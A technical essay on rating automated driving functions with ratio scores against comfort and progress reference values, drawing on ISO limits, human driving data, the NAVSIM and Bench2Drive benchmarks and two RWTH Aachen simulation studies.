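The cruise-control standard, ISO 15622, was written for cars with drivers. Its stated aim is partial automation that relieves the driver, on roads closed to pedestrians and non-motorised vehicles, and it does not require the system to react to stationary objects. A driver who finds the automatic braking too weak can brake harder. Peng, Wei and colleagues warn in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* that the standard's limits may not be relevant to Level 4 vehicles, because their users have a different kind of control. The Aachen studies nevertheless apply the limits to a prototype ADF in tight curves and at T-junctions.

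The mismatch matters most in an emergency. A Level 4 car has to do all of its own braking, and the stress-testing study gives a range of 3.5 to 8.5 m/s² for drivers' emergency braking. If a child runs into the road and the car stops in time by braking at 8 m/s², its deceleration score is 3.5/8 = 0.44, even though it braked correctly.

It is also unclear why the committee chose these numbers. De Winkel and colleagues point out that ISO 22179 offers no empirical grounds for its acceleration and jerk limits. The limits were adopted by vote, since a draft becomes an International Standard if at least 75 per cent of the member bodies voting approve it (ISO, 2009). *An overview of standards and evaluation criteria* (Souman, van Weperen and van Dam, 2021) defines a standard as a documented way of doing something on which experts have agreed. Agreement among people who build cruise controls has some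 value, because they know what customers complain about. But they also know what brakes and radars can do and what their employers can afford, and we can't tell from the final number which of these considerations decided it.

Even a well-founded maximum would not be a target. A car that takes every bend at 2.9 m/s² stays within the lane-keeping limit, but few people would find the ride comfortable. The energy-consumption study also treats the ISO values as comfort limits, but its simulations of comfortable driving use stricter limits.

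Published limits still have advantages over a threshold that a company picks for itself after seeing the results. Anybody can look them up, they change only through a formal revision, and a developer whose car fails cannot quietly relax them. The developer keeps some discretion, though, because someone has to choose between two standards, between the low-speed and high-speed values, and between a peak and an average. A published limit is a sound basis for comparing two versions of an ADF or for picking out drives that deserve a closer look, but it is only weak support for a rating of "good".

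### Thresholds from experiments

The thresholds in use differ widely, even though experiments seem to offer what the standards lack, a threshold based on the opinions of people who felt the motion. For jerk, *Toward a Holistic Multi-Criteria Trajectory Evaluation Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2025) adopts a comfort limit of 0.9 m/s³ from an earlier study. *Test Case Generation for Drivability Requirements of an Automotive Cruise Controller* (2023), also citing earlier work, sets the limit at 10 m/s³ and describes this as comfortable for the driver and passengers. A drive with a peak jerk of 4 m/s³ scores 0.23 against the 0.9 m/s³ limit, 1.25 against the Aachen reference of 5 m/s³ and 2.5 against the 10 m/s³ limit.

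A factor of eleven is too large for differences in taste to explain. Experimenters use different vehicles, filter the signal differently and ask different questions. Some of the older work concerns trains, where standing passengers tolerate less than seated ones. Papers that cite a threshold second- or third-hand tend to give the number without these conditions.

"Experimental" values can also come from engineers trying values out on a simulator. The cruise controller's developers found their acceleration limits this way and then checked them against the literature. They allow 5 m/s² for speeding up and 3.5 m/s² for braking. The limit for speeding up is above the ISO limit at any speed. It is also higher than the braking limit, whereas ISO 15622 permits harder braking than acceleration.

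### What human drivers do

A third approach is to record people driving and use their behaviour as the reference. It assumes that drivers mostly avoid motion they dislike, so engineers don't have to ask anyone about comfort. They often use a high percentile of the recorded values. If they count by manoeuvre, only one manoeuvre in a hundred exceeds the 99th percentile of acceleration.

The reference value depends on the data. De Winkel and colleagues cite a large naturalistic study of people's everyday driving with a 99th percentile of 2.85 m/s². In their own recordings of urban driving in The Hague, the 99th percentile was 2.2 m/s². An automated driving function that peaks at 2.5 m/s² therefore scores 0.88 against the naturalistic study and 1.14 against the Hague recordings. The two data sets cover different drivers and roads, so an engineer rating a city robotaxi would do better with city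 data.

A 99th percentile also describes unusually harsh driving, which readers can easily forget when a table labels it the "human" level. The stress-testing study reproduces average decelerations for drivers slowing down from various speeds, and the highest is about 2.1 m/s². An ADF that brakes at 3 m/s² on a motorway is within the ISO limit, with a score of 1.17, but it brakes considerably harder than people usually do, with a score of only 0.71 against the highest average.

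Reference values for jerk can depend more on how researchers process the recording than on how people drove. In the naturalistic study, the 99th percentile was 2.6 m/s³ after researchers smoothed the acceleration over one second and then calculated jerk over 0.3 seconds. De Winkel and colleagues suspect that such filtering removes jerks that people would have found uncomfortable, so they tested values of up to 15 m/s³ in their own experiment.

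In the late turn into the 50 m curve, acceleration rises by 2 m/s² in a quarter of a second, which gives a jerk of 8 m/s³. A one-second moving average spreads that rise over more than a second and reduces the peak jerk to 2 m/s³. If the ADF turns in gently and the rise takes a full second, the same processing gives about 1.9 m/s³, so two manoeuvres whose raw jerk differs by a factor of four look nearly identical. Dividing the human reference of 2.6 m/s³ by the raw jerk from a simulator gives the late turn a score of 0.33, but if the simulator jerk were smoothed in the same way as the reference, the score would be 1.3. Real sensor data needs some smoothing because calculating jerk amplifies noise, but the reference and the measurement need the same treatment.

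Standards sometimes use human data as well. ISO 22179 sets design values for lateral acceleration in motorway curves at 2.0 and 2.3 m/s², depending on the class of system, based on the behaviour of 95 per cent of drivers. The first edition of ISO 15622 (ISO, 2002) gives the same values and justification. These values determine how fast a system must be able to follow another car round a bend. For a radius of 125 m, the higher value gives a speed of √(2.3 × 125), or about 17 m/s. The complaint about missing evidence is therefore fair for the acceleration and braking limits, but not for every number in these documents.

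Engineers must also decide whose driving to copy. *Comfort by Construction* (Rothenhäusler, 2026) uses limits from three driver profiles: public transport, normal and aggressive. Every limit is strictest for public transport and loosest for aggressive, so a drive that meets the public transport limits also meets the other two sets. Approval rules use a different reference, the "competent and careful" driver, who is an ideal and not a percentile of any driver population.

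A reference that suits ordinary driving can mislead when engineers use it in a different kind of test. *Closed-Loop Aware Planning via Imitation-Free Speed Scoring* (Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Bench2Drive, a simulated benchmark of difficult traffic situations. Bench2Drive's comfort score is the share of moments at which acceleration, jerk and turning rates all lie within bounds fitted to human driving, mostly in normal conditions, from another benchmark, nuPlan. The right response in Bench2Drive is often a hard brake or a sharp swerve, which falls outside those bounds, while a car that stalls at a junction stays within them.

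The resulting scores look strange. Among twenty published methods, the one with the highest comfort score, 51.51, is one of the weakest at driving, while the best at driving score around 20. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues also cite an analysis of eight models in which comfort correlated at 0.97 with time spent standing still. That correlation does not count entirely against the human reference, because the analysis traced it to programming errors and to dividing the drive by time. Dividing it by distance instead reduced the correlation to 0.06. Even with both problems fixed, the bounds would still penalise a necessary emergency stop.

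### Other planners and the surrounding traffic

Whether 30 km/h is slow depends on the street and the surrounding traffic, so comfort limits don't help in rating progress. Engineers instead compare the ADF with another planner in the same situation, as in the progress score of the NAVSIM benchmark, or with the other vehicles there.

Bench2Drive uses nearby traffic as the reference for its efficiency score. It measures the car's speed at 20 checkpoints along each route, expresses each speed as a percentage of the speed of the surrounding traffic, and averages the results. A score of 100 means the car moved as fast as the others. Because the reference changes with the traffic, a car stuck in a jam doesn't lose marks for going slowly.

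The value of an efficiency score above 100 is less obvious. Aghajanzadeh and colleagues ran one trained model with two settings, one that picked the middle of the speeds it considered safe and one that accepted the fastest. With the faster setting, efficiency rose from 176 to 253, meaning the car averaged about two and a half times the speed of the traffic around it. Its driving score, which combines route completion with penalties for infractions, fell from 74.3 to 69.5. With a different underlying model, a similar rise in efficiency reduced the driving score by only half a point, so the efficiency score alone does not show how much the extra speed lowers the driving score.

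This sort of reference also changes over time. If a simulator's programmers slow its traffic, every ADF scores as more efficient even though its software is the same. If a team replaces the comparison planner with a better one, all the old scores are too high to compare with new ones. Scores from different years are then comparable only if someone has kept the old traffic model or planner and runs the new software against it.

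## Dividing by a reference

Engineers turn a measurement into a ratio score with one division. If less of a metric is better, as with peak lateral acceleration, they divide the reference value *r* by the measured value *m*:

score = *r* / *m*.

If more is better, as with the distance a car covers in a given time, the fraction is the other way up:

score = *m* / *r*.

Either way, a score of 1 matches the reference, and a higher score is better. A car that corners at 4 m/s² against a reference of 3 m/s² and a car that covers 30 m against a reference of 40 m both score 0.75, but they do not necessarily drive equally well.

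### Open-ended and clipped scores

The two Aachen studies treat the top of the scale differently. Becker and colleagues leave it open, so any value of 1 or more counts as good and a very gentle drive can score 3 or 10. Konthala and colleagues keep every score between 0, which they call very poor, and 1, which they call good. The simplest way to do this is clipping, which means cutting the score off at a limit:

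score = min(1, *r* / *m*).

With a reference of 3 m/s², five drives through a curve would score as follows.

| Peak lateral acceleration (m/s²) | Open-ended score | Clipped score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Neither paper gives its formula, so both columns are inferences. The open-ended one is fairly safe, because Becker and colleagues write that they normalise each KPI with a reference value and that a measurement below 3 m/s² gives a score above 1. The description in Konthala and colleagues fits more than one formula. For example, a score could stay at 1 up to the reference and then fall linearly to 0 at twice the reference. The drive at 4 m/s² would then score 0.67 instead of 0.75, and the drive at 6 m/s² would score 0 instead of 0.5. The same drives count as good under both formulas, but the others get different scores,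 so reproducing the scores requires the code.

### What the division does to the data

The units cancel if the measurement and the reference use the same one. In multiples of gravity, 2 m/s² is 0.204 g and 3 m/s² is 0.306 g, and the score is still 1.5. The score is also the same whether an engineer measures a quantity or its inverse, which is true of few other scales. If a car takes 100 seconds to cover 1 km and the reference is 80 seconds, it scores 80/100 = 0.8. Its average speed is 10 m/s against a reference of 12.5 m/s, which also gives 10/12.5 = 0.8.

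The fixed pass mark of 1 is convenient when the reference changes during the drive. Under the speed-dependent cruise-control limits, the car that brakes at 4 m/s² from 10 m/s scores 1.13, while one that brakes at 3.8 m/s² from 25 m/s scores 3.5/3.8 = 0.92. The harder braking gets the better score, so an engineer has to calculate the score at every instant of the drive, not only at peak braking. Becker and colleagues keep the lowest score from each run.

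Percentages of a ratio score are easy to misread. A score of 0.75 means the car exceeded the reference by 33 per cent, not 25, and a score of 0.5 means it did so by 100 per cent. Konthala and colleagues describe a fall in their average score from 0.832 to 0.665 as a 20 per cent decline. For a single KPI with a fixed reference, the same fall would mean the measured value had risen by 25 per cent.

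An open-ended score grows without limit as the measured value approaches zero. The Aachen reference for stopping distance from the target is 0.5 m, so a car that stops 5 cm away scores 10 and one that stops 1 cm away scores 50, although no passenger could tell the difference. A car that stops exactly on target has no score, because the formula divides by zero. Near zero, small measurement errors also change the score greatly. If the true lateral acceleration on a nearly straight road is 0.1 m/s² and the sensor can be off by 0.05 m/s² either way, the score can be anywhere from 20 to 60. Some metrics are often exactly zero, such as the share of a run that the car spends standing still. Becker and colleagues include that share among their KPIs but give no reference value for it.

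Clipping solves this problem, but it also removes every difference between results better than the reference. A developer who softens the cornering from 3 to 2 m/s² will see no change in a clipped score. That loss may be acceptable, because an open-ended score rewards slowness. In the 50 m curve, a lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² corresponds to 44 km/h and one of 1 m/s² to about 25 km/h. A team that tuned its software for the highest open-ended score would make the car crawl. With clipping, driving slower than 44 km/h does not raise the score, so the team can work on something else.

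No finite lateral acceleration gives a score of 0. A family car on a dry road loses its grip at around 9 m/s², which scores 0.33, so roughly the bottom third of the scale goes unused. KPIs for which more is better can score 0, as distance does when the car never moves. Two KPIs scored from 0 to 1 can therefore have different worst scores in practice. If "very poor" is to mean 0 for lateral acceleration, the scoring needs a separate rule, for instance that a crashed run scores 0.

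The ratio also works only for a metric with a natural zero and no negative values. Acceleration along the road is negative under braking, so engineers take its magnitude or rate braking separately. Koegeler and Leitner count the distance left after an emergency stop as negative after an impact, which would give a negative score. An infinite time to collision is still infinite when divided by any reference, so the score has to be clipped.

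### Do equal scores mean equal quality?

People who put ratio scores side by side on a chart usually want to compare them. They might conclude that an ADF with 0.9 for jerk and 0.7 for lateral acceleration has more of a problem with its cornering speed than with its smoothness. The case for reading the scores in this way is:

1. Metrics come in different units, so nobody can compare or average them as they are.
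2. Each reference value marks the same level of quality for its own metric.
3. Equal ratios mean equal quality, so exceeding the reference by a third is equally bad for every metric.
4. Therefore, equal scores on different KPIs mean equally good driving.

The point about units is true, but it only shows that the numbers must be normalised somehow, not that the ratio is better than other methods.

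Reference values usually don't mark the same level of acceptability, because they come from such different sources. In the Aachen scheme, a car scores 1 for cornering at 3 m/s² and also for stopping half a metre from its target. Passengers would feel the cornering in every bend but might never notice exactly where the car stopped. Researchers could calibrate the references by setting each one at the value where, say, one passenger in ten complains. The references would then mark the same level, at least for passengers like those in the experiment. But this requires an experiment for every metric, and a limit copied from a cruise control standard would not necessarily mark that level.

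Equal ratios need not mean equal quality, even with perfect calibration. Suppose an engineer rates the 50 m curve by speed instead of lateral acceleration. A lateral acceleration of 3 m/s² corresponds to 12.2 m/s there, so the two references describe the same cornering. A car that takes the curve at 10 m/s has a lateral acceleration of 2 m/s². It scores 3/2 = 1.5 for acceleration and 12.2/10 = 1.22 for speed on the same drive. Acceleration rises with the square of speed, so the acceleration score is always the square of the speed score, and the two agree only at 1. A given score therefore cannot stand for the same level of quality on both measures, because this drive would then have two different levels of quality.

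Psychology provides some support for ratios. According to Weber's law, people tend to notice proportional rather than absolute changes in a stimulus, so the step from 1 to 2 m/s² might feel about as large as the step from 2 to 4 m/s². But if that holds for acceleration in a car, the right scale is the logarithm of the ratio. Halving the acceleration from 3 to 1.5 m/s² raises the open-ended score by 1, while doubling it from 3 to 6 m/s² lowers the score by only 0.5. The base-2 logarithm of the score changes by 1 in both cases.

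A more modest defence of the open-ended ratio is that engineers need only a ranking and a pass mark. For one KPI with a fixed reference, the ratio provides both, because it puts drives in the right order and shows which of them exceeded the reference. Engineers don't need to assume anything about equal quality until they start to average.

### Averaging over several runs

Engineers rarely report a single run. If two runs of a scenario peak at 2 and 6 m/s², their open-ended scores are 1.5 and 0.5, and the mean score is 1.0, which counts as good. If the engineer averages the peaks first, the mean is 4 m/s² and the score is 0.75, which does not count as good.

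With open-ended scores for which less is better, dividing before averaging always gives a higher result than averaging first, unless all the runs are identical. The curve of *r*/*m* is steep for small values and flat for large ones, so a gentle run raises the mean by more than an equally unusual harsh run lowers it. Becker and colleagues divide first, and their charts show the mean, over ten runs, of the lowest score in each run. Suppose that nine of ten runs peaked at 6 m/s², twice the reference, and that in the tenth the car drove very slowly and peaked at 0.5 m/s². The mean score would be (9 × 0.5 + 6)/10 = 1.05, which would count as good driving even though nine of the ten runs were bad.

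Clipping prevents this, since the slow run then counts as 1 and the mean is 0.55. The order of scoring and averaging still matters, but either order can give the higher result. Peaks of 1 and 5 m/s² have a mean clipped score of 0.8, while their mean peak of 3 m/s² scores 1. For peaks of 4 and 8 m/s², the mean clipped score is 0.56, while the mean peak of 6 m/s² scores 0.5.

With the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of *n* values, it makes no difference whether one averages or divides by the reference first. The geometric mean of the scores 1.5 and 0.5 is 0.87. The geometric mean of the peaks 2 and 6 m/s² is 3.46 m/s², and dividing the reference of 3 m/s² by this also gives 0.87. The drawback is that one run with a score of 0 makes the result 0.

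Any average can hide a run that was harsh for the passenger, such as the one at 6 m/s². Engineers who report a mean score should therefore also report how many runs scored below 1 and the lowest score. They should also state whether they divided or averaged first, because readers can't work that out from the result.

### Ego progress in NAVSIM

NAVSIM is a benchmark for planning software, built from recordings of real traffic. For each scene, the planner receives camera images and other sensor data and submits a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulator then moves the car along that path. In the first version of the benchmark, all other road users repeat their recorded movements, whatever the car does. One of the resulting scores, ego progress, measures how far the car gets ("ego" is the usual term for the vehicle under test). Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DriveCritic*, print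 the formula:

EP = min(1, *d*_ego / *d*_ref),

where *d*_ego is the distance the car covers along its route and *d*_ref is a reference distance for the same scene. If the reference is 40 m, a car that covers 30 m scores 0.75. A car that covers 44 m would score 1.1, but clipping reduces this to 1.

NAVSIM clips the ratio, so a car gets no extra credit for going further than the reference. Clipping makes sense because a car that drives faster than its reference may be driving worse, as in Bench2Drive.

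The benchmark also drops the ratio if the reference is under 5 m over four seconds, which is slower than walking pace. In a queue, the reference might be 1 m and the car might creep forward 0.4 m. It would score 0.4 for a shortfall of 0.6 m, while the same shortfall against a reference of 40 m lowers the score by only 0.015. The rule removes such cases but creates a jump in the scoring at 5 m. A car that does not move scores 0 when the reference is 5.1 m, but its low ratio no longer counts when the reference is 4.9 m.

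Papers do not quite agree on where the reference distance comes from. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced the benchmark, describes it as an approximate upper bound on safe progress, which a rule-based planner called PDM-Closed finds by trying out a set of candidate paths. *MORE* (2026) gives the same account. *Driving on Registers* (2026) adds that this planner has access to complete ground-truth information, whereas the planner under test has to infer where everything is from its sensors. *DriveVLA-M0* (2026) mentions only "normalized longitudinal progress" and names no reference. *PlanWAM* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes progress as "normalized within the proposal set", which sounds like a different method.

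The two formulas may be equivalent. If the set contains only the submitted path and the PDM-Closed path, dividing by the longer distance gives *d*_ego / max(*d*_ego, *d*_ref), which equals min(1, *d*_ego / *d*_ref). But PlanWAM also generates 64 candidate paths for each scene. If those were the set, the reference would be the planner's own furthest candidate, and a planner whose candidates were all slow could score 1. Xu and colleagues used the official evaluator for their results, so the two-path reading is much more likely. Readers can check this in the scoring code, which *S2Planner* (2026) names as the reference implementation.

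The "safe upper bound" is also neither entirely safe nor strictly an upper bound. *Driving on Registers* lists an average of 94.6 out of 100 for PDM-Closed on avoiding at-fault collisions, so it sometimes causes crashes in this simulation. The score has to be clipped because other planners can get further than PDM-Closed. Song and colleagues call the bound "context-blind", and even the human drivers in the recordings average only 0.87 to 0.88. A score of 1 therefore means that the car got at least as far as PDM-Closed did, which is not always as far as it should have gone.

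The order of averaging matters here too, even though higher values are better, because the reference differs from scene to scene. Suppose a car covers 20 m of a possible 40 m in one scene and all of a possible 10 m in another. The mean of the two ratios is 0.75, but the ratio of the total distances is 30 m to 50 m, or 0.6. The benchmark calculates a score for each scene and then averages the scores, so a slow scene counts as much as a fast one.

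The same applies to the benchmark's total score, which combines progress with other subscores. *S2Planner* warns against recalculating the total from averages over the whole dataset. For PlanWAM, putting the five average subscores into the formula gives 92.5, whereas the official total is 93.8. The likely reason is that several failures often occur in the same scene. A collision already reduces a scene's total to 0, so another low subscore in that scene can't reduce the total further, but it does lower the average for that subscore. The 1.3-point gap is larger than PlanWAM's 0.7-point lead over DrivoR, the planner on which Xu and colleagues built it.

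### Other scales for the same drives

Pass/fail thresholds, min–max scaling, z-scores and linear deficits also remove the units. The table applies each to the five drives introduced at the start, with signs chosen so that higher values are better. The pass/fail limit is 3 m/s², and the linear deficit reaches 0 at 6 m/s².

| Peak (m/s²) | Clipped ratio | Pass/fail | Min–max | z-score | Linear deficit |
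|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.28 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.12 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.46 | 0.33 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | −1.63 | 0 |

A pass/fail threshold needs the fewest assumptions, since nobody has to decide how much worse 6 m/s² is than 4 m/s². It suits unacceptable events, such as leaving the road. It is crude for comfort, because with a limit of 3 m/s², a drive at 2.99 m/s² gets full marks and one at 3.01 m/s² gets nothing. NAVSIM nevertheless scores comfort and time to collision this way. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2025) describes the second version of the benchmark, in which ego progress is the only one of nine subscores that can take any value between 0 and 1.

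Averaging over more than 12,000 test scenes turns each pass/fail subscore into a percentage of scenes passed, but planners fail too rarely for this percentage to be informative. Xu and colleagues compare 15 trained planners on the first version of the benchmark. The planners' comfort scores all lie between 99.3 and 100, so comfort hardly distinguishes them, while their progress scores range from 80.4 to 91.0. Some of this contrast must come from lenient comfort limits, but a pass/fail score cannot show whether a planner is just inside the limits or far below them.

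Min–max scaling gives the best drive in the group 1 and the worst 0, and places the others in proportion. A z-score is the number of standard deviations between a drive and the group's mean. Neither needs a reference value, which is useful when no credible one exists, but both depend on the rest of the group. If a sixth drive peaks at 8 m/s², the min–max score of the drive at 6 m/s² rises from 0 to 0.29, and the z-score of the drive at 4 m/s² rises from −0.46 to 0, the group average, although neither drive has changed. If all the drives peak between 1 and 2 m/s², the one at 2 m/s² gets a min–max score of 0, although few passengers would complain. These scales are suitable for ranking versions tested together, but they can't show whether any of them is good enough.

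SafeBench, a platform for testing driving software in dangerous simulated scenarios, uses a linear deficit for metrics where less is better. The score is 1 − *m*/*m*_max, where *m*_max is the highest value allowed. Each extra unit lowers the score by the same amount, and a measurement of zero scores 1. This makes the linear deficit a better choice than the ratio for collision rates, which are often zero.

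Published results show the even slope. *FREA* (Chen, Lei and colleagues, 2024) used SafeBench's metrics to test driving software against different kinds of simulated traffic. At one set of junctions, a planner called PlanT collided in 10, 45 and 61 per cent of runs, depending on the traffic, with overall scores of 86, 72 and 65 out of 100. The score fell by about four points for each additional ten percentage points of collisions, at both ends of the range. If the overall score had used an open-ended ratio for collisions, the same rise would have lowered it far more at the low end.

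The choice of *m*_max matters as much as the choice of a reference value. A drive at 3 m/s² scores 0.5 if the maximum is 6 m/s² but 0 if the maximum is 3 m/s², although the same drive scores 1 on the Aachen ratio. Because the standard sets 3 m/s² as a maximum, the value fits better as *m*_max than as a mark for good driving.

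## Two simulation studies that used ratio scores

The scores and reference values used as examples so far come from two studies by researchers at RWTH Aachen's Institute for Automotive Engineering (ika). In both, the researchers rated a prototype ADF on roads of different shapes, without other traffic. They varied only the road because, as Becker and colleagues point out, most earlier research had varied the surrounding traffic, although road layout also affects safety.

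### One road property at a time

The 2023 study used two roads, a curve and a T-junction where the car turns right. Becker and colleagues varied two properties of each road, with three settings per property. For each setting, a program drew ten values from a normal distribution and built a version of the road from each, which gave 60 runs per road and 120 in total.

| Road | Property varied | Mean value in each setting | Other property |
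|---|---|---|---|
| Curve | Radius | 12, 20 and 30 m | Lane width 3.25 m |
| Curve | Lane width | 3.0, 3.25 and 3.75 m | Radius 50 m |
| T-junction | Angle between the roads | 45°, 90° and 135° | Size 15 m |
| T-junction | Size, from the centre to the start of the turning lanes | 15, 20 and 30 m | Angle 90° |

The ranges come from road construction guidelines and real road networks. *Road Network Variation Based on HD Map Analysis* (Becker, Geller and Eckstein, 2022) had already proposed a method for extracting such values from detailed maps.

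Much of the 2023 paper is about automating the tests. One tool writes each road in OpenDRIVE, a standard format for simulation maps, and other tools convert it into the formats that the CarMaker simulator and the ADF need. A test manager then loads the scenarios one by one, runs them and calculates the scores.

Four of the eight KPIs measure motion along the road (acceleration, deceleration, and positive and negative jerk), and two measure lateral acceleration and lateral jerk. The other two are the share of time the car stands still and its final distance from the target. The radar charts average the lowest score from each run, so they reflect the runs' worst moments.

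### Results on the curve

The ADF scored best for lateral acceleration in the widest curves, and its scores for lateral jerk and deceleration also improved as the curve radius increased. Most of the other scores hardly changed. Becker and colleagues conclude from the KPIs that the ADF behaves better when curves are not too narrow.

The lower scores in tight curves indicate that the ADF did not slow down enough to make up for the sharper bend, which a developer can correct. At a given speed, the lateral acceleration is 2.5 times as high in a 12 m curve as in a 30 m one, but the ADF chooses its own speed. It would stay exactly at the reference of 3 m/s², and score 1 in all three curves, if it slowed to about 22 km/h for a radius of 12 m, 28 km/h for 20 m and 34 km/h for 30 m.

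Lane width made no visible difference in the radar chart, but when Becker and colleagues plotted lateral jerk separately, the two narrower lanes scored better than the widest. They suggest that the ADF tolerates larger deviations in a wide lane and so has to correct its position more often. That is plausible, but they do not report how often the ADF corrected its steering. With ten runs per setting and several KPIs, a difference like this could also appear in one of them by chance.

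### Results at the T-junction

A larger angle makes the right turn gentler and, as expected, raised the scores for lateral acceleration and lateral jerk. The deceleration score, however, was better in sharper turns. Becker and colleagues call this counterintuitive and suggest that the ADF might plan tight turns better and so brake more smoothly.

The speed-dependent reference value could also have contributed. A car braking at 3 m/s² scores 1.5 at 10 m/s but 1.67 at 5 m/s, so a car that approaches a sharp turn slowly gets a more lenient rating. This can't be the whole explanation, because the same reference applied on the curve, where tighter bends lowered the deceleration score. The lowest score of a run does not show where it occurred, so the harshest braking could also have happened when the car stopped at its target, well after the turn.

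The scores were similar at all three junction sizes, although Becker and colleagues had thought that an ADF might handle wider turning lanes better. They add that this finding needs more extensive validation, which is sensible with ten runs per size.

Some distance-to-target scores at the junction were below 1, which means that the car stopped more than half a metre from its target. Becker and colleagues think the route planner sometimes stopped the car too early or let it overshoot. If the score is the open-ended ratio, a mean below 1 also implies that none of the ten runs ended within 5 cm of the target, because a single score of 10 would raise the mean to at least 1. This KPI exposed a fault that the pass/fail criteria for collisions and leaving the road would have missed.

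Becker and colleagues state that their evaluation "points out tendencies only" and that the experiments were meant to show that the tool chain works. This is a good defence of the comparisons between roads, because the ADF, the simulator and the reference values stayed the same while one property of the road changed. A lower lateral acceleration score therefore means harder cornering, regardless of what a score of 1 means to passengers. But they also say that the acceleration and jerk KPIs correlate with passengers' sense of comfort, which they cite no evidence for and which cannot be inferred from a working tool chain.

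### A larger study with open-source tools

Becker and colleagues wanted to replace the commercial parts of their tool chain, and Konthala and colleagues did so a year later, using the open-source simulator CARLA and a standard format for describing scenarios. They tested 1,460 road variations from eight logical scenarios. Both papers cite the same description of the ADF, so it has the same origin. The roads now had one lane in each direction, the parameter values were evenly spaced instead of random, and a new "complex road" combined a T-junction with a curve.

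| Road | Mean score (0 = very poor, 1 = good) |
|---|---|
| T-junction | 0.816 |
| Curve, overall | 0.737 |
| Curve to the right | 0.832 |
| Curve to the left | 0.665 |
| Complex road | 0.605 |

At the T-junction, the ADF braked in good time and kept to the middle of its lane, though its lateral acceleration could be improved. Junction size again had little effect. When Konthala and colleagues compared the longitudinal acceleration with ISO 2631, a vibration standard, they found only a minor trend towards more comfort at larger junctions.

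The ADF crashed many times on the complex road, especially in sharp curves and narrow lanes. It also slowed down for curves and then accelerated rapidly, which lowered its acceleration scores. Konthala and colleagues suspect that the transitions between junctions and connecting roads caused some of the swaying they observed. The complex road was a worthwhile addition because testing curves and junctions in isolation would not have included these transitions.

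### Why left curves scored lower

The gap between left and right curves is hard to explain by the road's geometry, which should have favoured the left curves. The car drives on the right, so in a left curve it is in the outer lane and follows a slightly wider arc. For a road with a radius of 100 m and lanes 3.5 m wide, this makes the lateral acceleration about 3 per cent lower than in a right curve at the same speed. The lanes in the left-curve tests were also wider (3.4 to 4.5 m, against 3.0 to 4.0 m), and the ADF tended to do better in wider lanes.

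Failed runs probably explain little of the gap between the mean scores for left curves (0.665) and right curves (0.832). Six left-curve simulations failed and no right-curve ones did, but Konthala and colleagues do not explain how failures count towards the mean. If a failed run scores 0 and the other left-curve runs averaged 0.832, a fifth of the left-curve runs would have had to fail to produce the gap. Six failures would be a fifth of about 30 runs, but there were probably many more runs than that, because the eight logical scenarios average more than 180 variations each.

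The remaining possible causes are the ADF itself, its connection to the simulator, or a difference in the test roads. The paper does not give the curve radius that was held fixed while lane width varied, and tighter left curves could have produced the gap. A developer would next want to run mirror images of the same curves. The scores were useful because they revealed an asymmetry worth investigating, though not its cause.

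### The radius at which the function fails

For left curves, Konthala and colleagues also identified a critical radius, below which the ADF failed to complete the drive. It was about 86 m in lanes 4.0 m wide, 118 m in lanes 3.75 m wide and 177 m in lanes 3.5 m wide. Narrowing the lane by half a metre roughly doubled the radius the ADF needed. The 2023 study could not have shown this relationship, because it varied lane width and radius one at a time.

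This is arguably the most useful result of either study for someone deciding where an ADF may drive. It also does not depend on a reference value, since the car either completes the curve or does not. The average score for acceleration and jerk fell as the curves became tighter, so it gives some warning of the limit. This average was also higher in wider lanes, but in the 2023 study lateral jerk was worst in the widest lane. The two results concern different KPIs and curves, so they do not strictly contradict each other, but they give little support to a general rule about lane width.

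The exact figures are less certain than the trend, because the three thresholds are based on only six failures. If the tested radii ran from 50 to 500 m in steps of 50 m, for example, six curves would lie below the three critical radii, and each threshold could be anywhere within a 50 m gap. The test framework also repeated failed simulations up to a fixed number of attempts, so a curve that the ADF failed at first and then completed may count as a success, even though a passenger would have had only the first attempt.

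The paper does not give the driving speed either. In a curve with a radius of 177 m, the lateral acceleration is 1.1 m/s² at 50 km/h and 4.4 m/s² at 100 km/h. A failure at 50 km/h would point to a serious steering problem, but one at 100 km/h might only mean that the ADF should have slowed down.

The limits may also be specific to this set-up. Becker and colleagues report no failed runs on curves with 3.25 m wide lanes and radii of 12 to 30 m, which are far smaller than any of the critical radii. The simulator changed between the studies, and the ADF may have changed too. In *Integration of an Agent Model into an Open Simulation Architecture*, Geller, Becker and colleagues (2026) ran one model of a human driver in CarMaker, CARLA and a third simulator, OpenPASS. The behaviour was similar, but they advise caution when comparing results across simulators, because differences in time steps and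 vehicle dynamics can affect the exact values.

### How good is 0.737?

Konthala and colleagues define only the ends of their scale, so they don't state whether a mean of 0.737 is acceptable. The same mean could describe rides that a passenger would surely find different. If it covers six KPIs and each is a clipped ratio, all six could score 0.737, with every measurement 36 per cent above its reference, or four could score 1 and two could score 0.21, with those two measurements nearly five times their references. The mean also depends on the roads tested. With the same software, a set with 57 per cent left curves gives 0.737, while an equal split of left and right curves gives about 0.75.

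The problem is clearer on the complex road. The mean score there was 0.605, from a set of runs with many crashes. A car that never crashed but exceeded every reference by 65 per cent would score about the same, although passengers and regulators would not treat the two cars as equals.

Two comparisons would have made the mean scores easier to interpret, but neither study included them. Passengers could have rated a sample of the drives in a moving simulator or a real car, and people could have driven the same roads. If human drivers also averaged about 0.6 on the complex road without crashing, the low score would reflect a demanding road or strict reference values, and the ADF's main problem would be the crashes. If they averaged 0.95, the ADF would be driving much more harshly than necessary.

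### Later work at the institute

There seems to be no direct follow-up. ika's *Presentations and articles*, which covers June 2024 to October 2025, lists no further study of road shape with these KPIs and none in which passengers rate the scored drives. Becker has since left the institute. Küppers, the second author of the 2023 study, has turned to studying recorded driving. The programme of VDI Wissensforum's *38. VDI-Tagung Fahrerassistenzsysteme und Automatisiertes Fahren* (2025), a German conference on automated driving, describes a talk by him and Eckstein on using such data to find out which surroundings influence how people drive. This research could eventually supply the missing human baseline.

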